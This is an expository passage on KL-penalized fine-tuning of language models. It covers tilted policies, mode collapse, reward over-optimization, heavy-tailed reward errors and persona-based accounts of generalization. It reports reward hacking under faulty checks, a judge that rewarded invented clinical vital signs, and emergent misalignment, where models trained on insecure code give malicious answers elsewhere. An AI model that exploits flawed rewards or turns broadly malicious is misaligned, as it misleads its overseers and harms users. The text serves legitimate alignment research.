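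At small β, the reversed penalty still concentrates probability on the best strategy, though less extremely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total probability of all the other strategies, which is β times their total share under π0, divided by the best strategy's lead in reward. If π0 gives the best strategy a probability of 10 percent and its reward lead is 0.1, the others together have a probability of at most 0.9 percent at β = 0.001.

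*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not change. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes earn less. The training target is then a distribution with probabilities proportional to reward, and the KL penalty only pulls that target toward π0.

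### When training misses a varied target

Pass-or-fail rewards are the best setting for checking whether training misses its target, because the target is easy to describe. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer and a policy that gives many different correct answers both score 1. The penalty breaks the tie in favor of π0 conditioned on success, which is nearly the target when β is small. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this conditioned policy the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to π0 of all policies that are always correct.

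If a network cannot represent the filtered model, a small β becomes dangerous. The objective is a policy's accuracy minus β times its divergence from π0, so when β is small, a slight lead in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, one policy is correct 93 percent of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions, while another is correct 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. The second policy has the higher objective once β falls below about 0.064.

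A language model can memorize one correct text fairly easily by learning which token comes next at each position. Producing all the correct texts in the right proportions is harder because the model must coordinate its choices across the whole text. Dymetman therefore expects networks that can't match the filtered model to drift toward a few correct outputs as β shrinks.

A toy experiment illustrates this. The model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an output is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't learn the rule directly, but it can still write correct outputs by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, outputs that repeat one token made up 97 percent of what it wrote. At β = 0.1, a single output made up 97 percent, although the filtered model spreads its probability over all nine correct outputs.

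The same small model could have come closer to the filtered model, but it would have been correct less often than the collapsed model. The version that minimized KL(p‖π), where p is the filtered model, was correct only about 39 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for π0. A user who wants correct answers might well prefer the collapsed model.

The toy model is also much more limited than a real language model, since a transformer can see all the earlier tokens. Dymetman cites proofs that standard language models cannot represent some filtered models exactly, but calls the link to collapse a qualitative prediction. Another of Dymetman's results suggests that the path training takes can cause collapse even when the network can represent the target. A version of the toy model that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed at small β when training started from π0. Starting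 from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, can be used to detect a missed target in real models. Tilting by a pass-or-fail reward raises the success probability on every problem that π0 sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the tilted policy should beat π0 at every k. Dymetman cites several studies in which training improved single attempts but reduced pass@k at large k, sometimes below the starting model's level. A model that does worse than π0 on a problem is not sampling from the tilted policy for that problem. A concentrated target cannot explain the drop, but poor generalization may explain part of it, because test problems usually differ from training problems.

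Some researchers now train on pass@k itself. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that the best policy for this objective is again a tilted policy, but with a different effective β for each problem. For k = 4, the effective β is 250 times the nominal value on a problem that the final policy solves 90 percent of the time, and about a third of the nominal value on a problem it solves 10 percent of the time. Training therefore tilts the policy less on easy problems and more on hard ones than the nominal β would.

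### Measuring the distance to the tilted policy

Measuring KL(π‖π*) directly requires an estimate of log Z. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) estimates log Z with sequential Monte Carlo, which Hwang and colleagues used to steer closed models. The method gives a lower bound on log Z, and also an upper bound if at least one exact sample from the target is available. The paper compares PPO, which minimizes KL(π‖π*), with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes KL(π*‖π).

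| Task | Method | KL(π‖π*) | KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Toxic stories | DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| One-star reviews | DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in missing text | PPO | 19.37 | 14.07 |
| Filling in missing text | DPG | 13.27 | 4.90 |

The first two tasks fit the posterior reading exactly, since the target is π0 conditioned on a classifier's label. PPO still ended about one nat from the target, the same distance as a policy that drops 63 percent of the target's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion. On the third task, both methods ended far from the target. The models were very small even by 2024 standards, so we can't infer from these figures how far a current model is from its target.

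With pass-or-fail rewards, engineers can estimate the distance without this machinery. If π0 succeeds with probability A and β is small, log Z is very nearly 1/β − log(1/A). The identity from the original derivation then gives

KL(π‖π*) ≈ KL(π‖π0) − log(1/A) + (1 − accuracy)/β

All three terms can be estimated from samples. The middle term is also how far the tilted policy is from π0, which is small. It is 1.4 nats for a problem that π0 solves one time in four, and 6.9 nats for one it solves one time in a thousand. If a trained model always solves the first problem but is 20 nats from π0, it is 18.6 nats from the tilted policy, so most of its movement did nothing to make its answers correct. The last term can be large even when failures are rare, since a failure rate of 1 percent adds 10 nats at β = 0.001.

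In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from the reference policy in both directions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model until its score on held-out competition problems peaked, made that version the new reference policy, and continued training with penalties of different strengths. Penalties of up to 0.1 only delayed a decline in the held-out score. A penalty of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped improvement. After 100 steps, KL(π‖π0) was much lower under stronger penalties, but KL(π0‖π) fell much less as the penalty increased. They conclude that the model was abandoning valid solutions.

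A large KL(π0‖π) does not by itself show this, because the tilted policy would have one too. It almost never gives the wrong answers that π0 often gives. For a problem that π0 solves half the time, the exact values are:

| β | KL(π*‖π0) | KL(π0‖π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 49.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 499.3 |

The trend is more informative than the size. As the penalty gets stronger, the second divergence should fall faster than the first, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. This suggests their models were not close to the tilted policy after 100 steps, though it doesn't show whether the models had lost correct solutions or wrong ones.

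### Training with little or no penalty

Reasoning-focused training now often uses a very small penalty or none. Huang and colleagues describe minimal penalties as typical and give DeepSeek-R1's β as 0.001. They build on DAPO, a prominent variant of GRPO that removes the penalty. Dymetman cites two 2025 works that recommend dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. As of November 2026, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* described the field as divided, with some methods omitting the penalty and some researchers reporting that a well-designed one improves accuracy and stability. These are researchers' descriptions of common practice rather than counts, and they concern training with automatic checks, whereas Lambert's report that most implementations keep the penalty concerned RLHF.

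Even training that includes the penalty may not optimize the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how software estimates the KL term from samples. An estimator can give the right divergence on average and still give the wrong gradient. At each token, the estimator popularized by GRPO gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the reversed penalty, so its optimum is generally not the tilted policy. Another estimator's gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. In experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, those trained on mathematics problems using the estimator with the correct gradient performed better on both mathematics and unrelated science questions.

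With a small, correctly computed penalty and an automatic check, training still has a definite target under the posterior reading, which is the filtered model. Only measurements can show whether a trained model is near that target. With no penalty, every policy that always passes the check is equally good, so the outcome depends on the starting point, the algorithm and when training stops.

A defender could repeat the earlier reply that limited training acts as a hidden penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealized learning dynamics, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. If each update multiplies every output's probability by exp(step size × reward) and rescales, then once the step sizes add up to t, the policy is exactly the tilted policy with β = 1/t. But ordinary gradients push common answers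 harder than rare ones, so a real run with no penalty need not follow this path.

The worst-case reading doesn't need training to reach π*, because its guarantee holds for any policy. But a small β protects against very little. Suppose a faulty check passes wrong programs that make up 1 percent of π0's outputs, overrating each by 1. The robust set can include this error only if β is at least 0.22. At β = 0.001, the set can reduce the reward uniformly across those programs by no more than 0.005.

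Even if training used no KL penalty, an engineer can measure KL(π‖π0) afterward and put it into the change-of-measure inequality, choosing the β that gives the tightest bound. For the faulty check, this bound is useful only while the policy is less than 4.6 nats from π0, because at that distance a policy could produce only the wrong programs.

### Aiming at the tilted policy directly

Some researchers train the model to match the tilted policy explicitly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, use a condition that holds for every output when π equals π*:

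log Z + log(π/π0) − r/β = 0

Training minimizes the square of the left-hand side. An earlier method, FlowRL, used a small extra network to predict log Z. When Liu and colleagues replaced its predictions with random numbers, average accuracy rose from 35.61 to 36.19 percent, so they dropped the network and instead estimated log Z by averaging over the responses already sampled for each prompt. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, 144 points above a FlowRL model of the same size. Their method trained stably on models of up to 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge.

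The random numbers did no harm because, when the samples come from the current policy, adding any constant to the left-hand side leaves the average gradient unchanged. That gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of reward minus β times the KL divergence, so matching the distribution and maximizing the penalized reward are the same procedure, as the derivation of π* implies. Liu and colleagues' gains must come from other differences, such as how they limit extreme updates or how strong a penalty they use.

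One of these differences changes the target, because Liu and colleagues divide log(π/π0) by the response length to keep training stable. If every response has 1,000 tokens, this makes the effective β 1,000 times smaller than the stated one. They also note that their proof identifies the target but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The contest ratings show that the method works well, but they don't measure the distance to π*, so they don't show that the model samples from the posterior.

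Other methods minimize a divergence that penalizes a model for missing parts of the target. Dymetman reports that a 2026 study by Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues varied the divergence between KL(p‖π) and KL(π‖p), where p is again the filtered model. Moving toward the first gave more variety and less precision. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates the first kind of divergence within each group of sampled responses, giving higher-reward responses more probability without dropping the others. The method can protect only responses that appear in the group, so it can't help restore an answer the model has stopped producing.

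Huang and colleagues fill that gap by adding one correct answer, sampled from the reference policy, to each group. Such an answer is an exact sample from the filtered model. Adding these answers stopped the decline in held-out scores, which penalties of up to 0.1 had only delayed. Ordinary training draws all its samples from the current policy, so once a correct method becomes rare, the model gets few chances to relearn it.

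Sampling from the filtered model preserves the reference policy's proportions, which may not be the ones people want. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of six cultural divides, using questions on which people reasonably disagree. The trained side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. Weaker penalties also made the models worse at arguing the other side when asked.

They propose that developers specify how often each view should appear and maximize the penalized reward while staying close to those proportions. The best policy under this objective changes how often each view appears but keeps the tilted policy's distribution of answers within each view. In their experiments, a practical version of the method raised the reward on one cultural divide and moved the balance of views on another closer to the chosen proportions.

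## What happens when the reward is wrong and is optimized harder

A model that samples exactly from the tilted policy can still perform poorly if the reward is wrong. The usual symptom is over-optimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward stops rising. A good interpretation of the KL penalty should predict that this will happen and when it will begin.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the proxy reward rises during RLHF roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0). Korbak and colleagues admitted that the posterior reading did not explain this relationship. The relationship follows from the formula for the tilted policy if the rewards of π0's outputs are normally distributed.

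### The square-root law

Let those rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared shift divided by 2σ², which here equals σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in reward = σ²/β = σ·√(2·KL)

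A tilted policy 2 nats from π0 therefore gains two standard deviations of reward, and one at 8 nats gains four.

The 2022 paper explained the pattern by noting that a small change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to its size and the divergence in proportion to its square. It also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh proved this for every policy, provided that the reward's tails under π0 are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The proof puts r − μ in place of Δ in the change-of-measure inequality, which gives

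gain ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds at every β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL), where it equals σ·√(2·KL). No algorithm can beat this limit. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to the divergence itself.

The derivation fills a gap in the posterior reading but doesn't favour it over the worst-case reading, because it uses only the formula that both share. It also describes finished policies at different values of β, whereas the original measurements followed single training runs. It explains those measurements only if the policy passes close to a series of tilted policies during training.

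### Where the true reward turns down

The classic measurements of the true reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies.

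As a policy moved away from π0, the proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. The gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence from π0 and a and b are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. Larger policies did not make it worse, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

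*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Over-optimization can therefore happen even when there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, policies reached a higher proxy reward at any given divergence. The theory predicts this, because no policy at the same divergence has a higher proxy reward than the tilted policy. But the gold reward at a given divergence did not measurably improve, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on the training settings.

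This is awkward for both readings. Moving closer to the posterior at a fixed distance from π0 added only error. The protection came from staying close to π0, as people who see the penalty as a practical device would expect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the penalty also limits how much a policy can learn. It proposes steering training toward regions where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward, arguing that the proxy is more accurate there.

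### When more optimization starts to hurt

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline by itself. Let V be the true reward, and suppose the proxy is V + X, where the error X is independent of V and both are normal. Gao and colleagues show that the true reward then always rises with the proxy. If noise makes up half of the proxy's variance, the true reward rises by half as much as the proxy, however far the optimization goes.

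As 1/β increases, the tilted policy's average true reward V changes at a rate equal to the covariance between V and the score r among its outputs. Average V therefore peaks when that covariance falls to zero, so that higher-scoring outputs no longer tend to be better. If V and r are jointly normal, tilting leaves their covariance unchanged and there is no peak. Average V can peak only if the relationship between score and quality weakens among high-scoring outputs.

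The 2022 paper on the helpful and harmless assistant found that its reward models became less well calibrated at higher scores. One agreed with people's preferences in 74 percent of comparisons between ordinary outputs, but in only 67 percent of comparisons between outputs from models already trained with RLHF. The paper attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring outputs in the comparison data.

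The three-output example shows both a delayed decline and an immediate one. The proxy rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, but suppose the true reward of C, the rarest output, is either 0 or −5. Both errors lie outside the robust set, so the table shows in brackets the lower floor that the change-of-measure inequality gives for the actual error.

| β | KL(π*‖π0) | Proxy reward | True reward if C is worth 0 | True reward if C is worth −5 |
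|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.259 | 0.136 (0.110) | −0.069 (−0.680) |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.630 | 0.182 (0.122) | −0.565 (−3.131) |
| 0.5 | 2.838 | 2.280 | 0.119 (0.054) | −3.484 (−4.836) |
| 0.25 | 4.571 | 2.992 | 0.003 (0.001) | −4.979 (−4.999) |

If C is worth 0, the true reward rises and then falls, as in the experiments. It peaks at 0.192 near β = 0.79. At β = 1, the tilted policy still earns twice as much as the reference policy, even though the reward error is too large for the guarantee to apply.

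If C is worth −5, perhaps because the flattering answer is also dangerous, even slight optimization does harm, because higher scores already go with lower quality among π0's own outputs. A strong penalty only limits the damage. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) covers such cases by letting the weight on the reward, normally 1/β, be zero or negative. In the example, a weight of −0.25 would give 0.048, slightly more than the reference policy's 0.040.

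The worst-case reading handles these cases better because its inequality has a term for the error. When C is worth 0, the floor rises and falls with the true reward. But calculating the floor requires knowing the error, and an engineer who knew the error could correct the reward. Under the posterior reading, every row of the table is a correct update on the reward at the chosen β. Its defenders can say that the evidence was misleading and that a small β gave it too much weight, but they need information from outside the update to know this.

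### How much optimization the data supports

Newer measurements link the useful amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

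This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm. Either way, extra data brings diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

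Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting. They sampled 8,192 answers per prompt from π0 and weighted each by exp(r/β), which tests the tilted policy directly instead of a network trained to approximate it.

Their explanation treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which some fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so the best a policy can do is pick the best of about 2pM draws. Combining this with the square-root law gives

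gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

They accordingly recommend a KL budget of about log(pM) nats. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

For a normal reward, this budget corresponds to β = σ/√(2·log(pM)). With 300,000 comparisons, β would be 0.20σ if every compared answer were relevant and 0.25σ if only one in a hundred were. Neither the Bayesian nor the worst-case reading gives a value of β for learned rewards, so a rule that depends this little on p would be useful. But the rule assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas a reward model is worth training because it can generalize between answers.

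Part of their proof also bears on the posterior reading. Their proxy is each answer's expected true reward given the comparison data. For any policy that chooses answers using this data, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward, so optimizing harder cannot reduce the true reward on average. A Bayesian with sound beliefs about the reward would therefore not expect over-optimization. When over-optimization occurs, the reward model's scores are not such expectations, perhaps because the model gives confident scores to outputs unlike any in its training data.

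### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root law fails when extreme rewards are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as with financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under π0, policies can have an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from π0 as small as we like.

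One such policy raises the total probability of outputs that score above a large threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the probability that an output from π0 scores above t. If the reward has a heavy tail under π0, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

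Suppose P is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces extreme outputs 1 percent of the time, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, and the gain in reward is still at least about 10. If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the gain would be at most 0.55 at the first divergence and 0.024 at the second.

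If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to π0 has almost the same true reward as π0, despite its enormous gain in measured reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because the policy need not be worse than π0. But if rare outputs can do enormous harm, the true reward also has a heavy tail, and a small divergence no longer limits the damage.

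Heavy-tailed error also removes the worst-case guarantee. The robust set and the weaker floors in the table both need the average of exp(Δ/β) under π0 to be finite. With heavy-tailed error, that average is infinite at every β, so strengthening the penalty doesn't help. Limits on output length keep the average finite in practice, but the floor may be far too low to be useful. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for smaller modelling errors that weaken with the square of the error, and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

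Kwa and colleagues have a more encouraging theorem for light-tailed V and X. If the two are independent and V has no upper limit, the true reward under the tilted policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Because exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), V has the same distribution as it would under an error-free reward at the same β. The error only adds divergence, without increasing V. The theorem requires tails light enough for the tilted policy to exist at every β, as it does for normal distributions.

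The theorem also depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues concede real reward models seem to violate. In their example, the true reward V is a standard normal variable and the proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. The average true reward of the top-scoring outputs approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs at the top of that range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Even so, the average does not grow without limit.

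### Conditioning on a high score

Heavy tails can still be a problem under the posterior reading, even though conditioning π0 on an event doesn't require the average of exp(r/β) to be finite. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) counts fine-tuning with a KL penalty among the ways to condition a pretrained model. Kwa and colleagues studied a simpler kind of conditioning, which keeps only the outputs of π0 that score above a threshold t, and used it to show that their result is not specific to KL divergence.

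Suppose the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold t rises, the average true reward of the outputs that pass returns to π0's average, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. For example, if the true reward V is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the average true reward of the passing outputs is about 3/t for large t, which is 0.1 at t = 30 and 0.01 at t = 300. If the error were also standard normal, this average would be about t/2 and would keep rising with t.

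The inference is correct in both cases, but it fails to find good outputs because we conditioned on a high score, not on high quality. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction with a camera that guards a diamond. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera, so conditioning on the camera showing a diamond is different from conditioning on the diamond being there. They note that we can only condition a predictive model on observations, and a reward score is an observation.

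### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The distribution of the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's distribution was ambiguous.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring one was only about two points above ordinary text, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They found no sign of a heavy tail, though a stronger search might find more overrated sequences.

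If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails are not needed to explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that error and quality depend on each other, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They cannot rule out that the reward models in the older experiments had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

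*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang and colleagues observe that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of all outputs but makes extreme scores far more influential. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty of β = 1 and tracked its quality with a stronger reward model. Quality rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from π0.

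They prevented the collapse by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π0 under π. For the policy that produced extreme outputs 1 percent of the time, the Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats and the KL divergence is 0.15. Raising the threshold to one million increases the Rényi divergence to 18.4 nats, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in reward finite even under many heavy-tailed distributions.

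The experiment somewhat overstates the advantage because it uses the same β for both penalties. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs get a stronger penalty. The powers also enlarge big scores, which weakens a fixed KL penalty relative to the reward. The theoretical difference still holds, and it suits the worst-case reading, in which engineers can choose a penalty to match the errors they expect. The optimum for order 2 is π0 multiplied by the amount by which the reward exceeds a cutoff. This resembles Bayes's rule, but the multiplier is not an independent likelihood because the cutoff depends on π0 and the divergence budget.

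### Looking for errors where optimization leads

An engineer can also try to find the reward's errors before training exploits them. Samples from π0 can easily miss rare outputs such as C. The 2022 paper on the helpful and harmless assistant instead collected new comparisons on outputs from its trained models, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. When the total amount of data was the same, crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the original data.

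Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label if they can afford only a few. An engineer uses the labels to correct a cheap judge, usually another language model, and then tilts π0 by the corrected reward. They prove that the resulting loss, measured by the penalized objective under the true reward, is at most

(1/2β) × coverage × variance of the remaining error

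The variance is computed over the distribution that the labelled outputs came from. Coverage is the largest factor by which tilting could make an output more common than it was in that distribution. Coverage is large when the labelled data rarely include an output that training might favour.

Their method, envelope sampling, minimizes the worst-case coverage over a set of plausible rewards close to the judge's. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any reward in the set could give that output after tilting, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose any one reward in the three-output example could be wrong by up to 2. At β = 1, the highest probabilities are 0.94 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.56 for C, so the method would choose C for 27 percent of the labels instead of 1 percent.

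Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The model originally chose the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time. Tilting it by the judge's reward at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7 percent, although the judge's mistakes were on answers the model seldom gave. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary outputs, the error rate was still above 33 percent. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, it was 2.1 percent. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could compute the tilted policy exactly, and the difference between the two labeling results comes entirely from the choice of outputs to label.

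A second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model served as the reference in place of physicians. A language model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent when the eight notes came from the original model, but lowered it to 1.0 percent when they came from envelope sampling.

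The method uses a worst-case set to decide where to check the judge's reward, not how much reward to deduct. Its guarantee has the same weakness as the robust set. Both assume that the true reward is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say engineers typically cannot verify. The two experiments also corrected the judge differently. Each label in the trivia test fixed the reward of one answer to one question, while the rewritten instructions in the other experiment changed the scores of notes that nobody had labelled.

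## How training generalizes beyond the prompts it used

Fine-tuning also changes how a model answers prompts outside its training set, and neither derivation covers this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which averages reward minus penalty over only the training prompts. If a policy could set its answers to each prompt separately, an optimal one would match the tilted policy on the training prompts and could answer other prompts in any way. If a reward model can score answers to a new prompt, the formula also defines a tilted policy for that prompt, but neither derivation gives a reason to expect training on other prompts to move the model toward it.

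Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one prompt affects others. *Wrong the Same Way* isolates this effect in experiments with faulty checks. Under plain gradient descent, the hacking rate of a policy with shared weights rose from 5 percent to 100 percent across the conditions tested. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt stayed below the starting model's rate throughout.

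### A posterior over outputs and a posterior over personas

People often run together two Bayesian claims about fine-tuning. The derivation of the tilted policy supports a claim about outputs, that tilting updates the probabilities of the possible replies to a given prompt. The other claim is about who is speaking. A model trained on human text has to predict many kinds of writer, so we can describe it as a mixture:

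π0(x|q) = Σ_h p(h|q)·p(x|q, h)

Here q is the prompt, x is the reply, and h is a persona, a character with stable traits whose words the model predicts. If this description is accurate, it follows algebraically that tilting on q multiplies each persona's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that persona would give. The conjecture is that the model uses much the same persona weights for every prompt, so training on one topic changes the weights on all topics.

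Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) sets out a version of this conjecture. It proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, from real people to fictional robots, and that users of an AI assistant are talking to one of them, the Assistant. In this account, later training refines the Assistant's personality but keeps it roughly within the range of personas the model already knew.

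The researchers also state the idea in Bayesian terms. Pretraining supplies a prior distribution over possible Assistants. Each training episode is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply. The result is a posterior over personas, which the wording of a prompt can shift further. This qualitative account gives no prior probabilities and no rule for how much one example should count, and generalized Bayes would not supply that rule either. The account is a separate hypothesis from the derivation of π*, although both use Bayes's rule. Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation or that it will remain accurate as post-training grows.

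### How narrow evidence could have broad effects

Suppose a model gives 99 percent of its weight to a careful persona and 1 percent to a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful persona accidentally writes an insecure program 5 percent of the time, and the malicious one writes one half the time. Each insecure program in the training data therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by ten. On unrelated questions, the malicious persona gives a harmful answer 40 percent of the time and the careful one never does.

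| Insecure programs in training | Weight of the malicious persona | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 36.4% |

None of the training data concerns the unrelated questions, but harmful answers to them appear because the same persona answers everything. If the user had instead asked for insecure code to show a security class, both personas would have supplied it about equally often, so the odds between them would not have changed and the harmful answers would have stayed at 0.4 percent.

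The example also shows that the two posteriors can differ. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning with a small β and reward every insecure program equally. The tilted policy is then the reference policy conditioned on writing insecure code. It gives the malicious persona a weight of 9.2 percent on each coding prompt, however many prompts there are. The persona posterior reaches 91 percent after three programs and near certainty after ten, because it is calculated as if one author wrote them all.

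### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered an effect of this kind in 2025, when they used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with an insecure program. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found rates of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

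Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as in the two-persona example. Later work makes this result less clear. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version seemed harmless on the original test but gave misaligned answers to some questions when the prompt resembled their training data. GPT-4o models did not show this effect. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that the educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the ordinary insecure versions.

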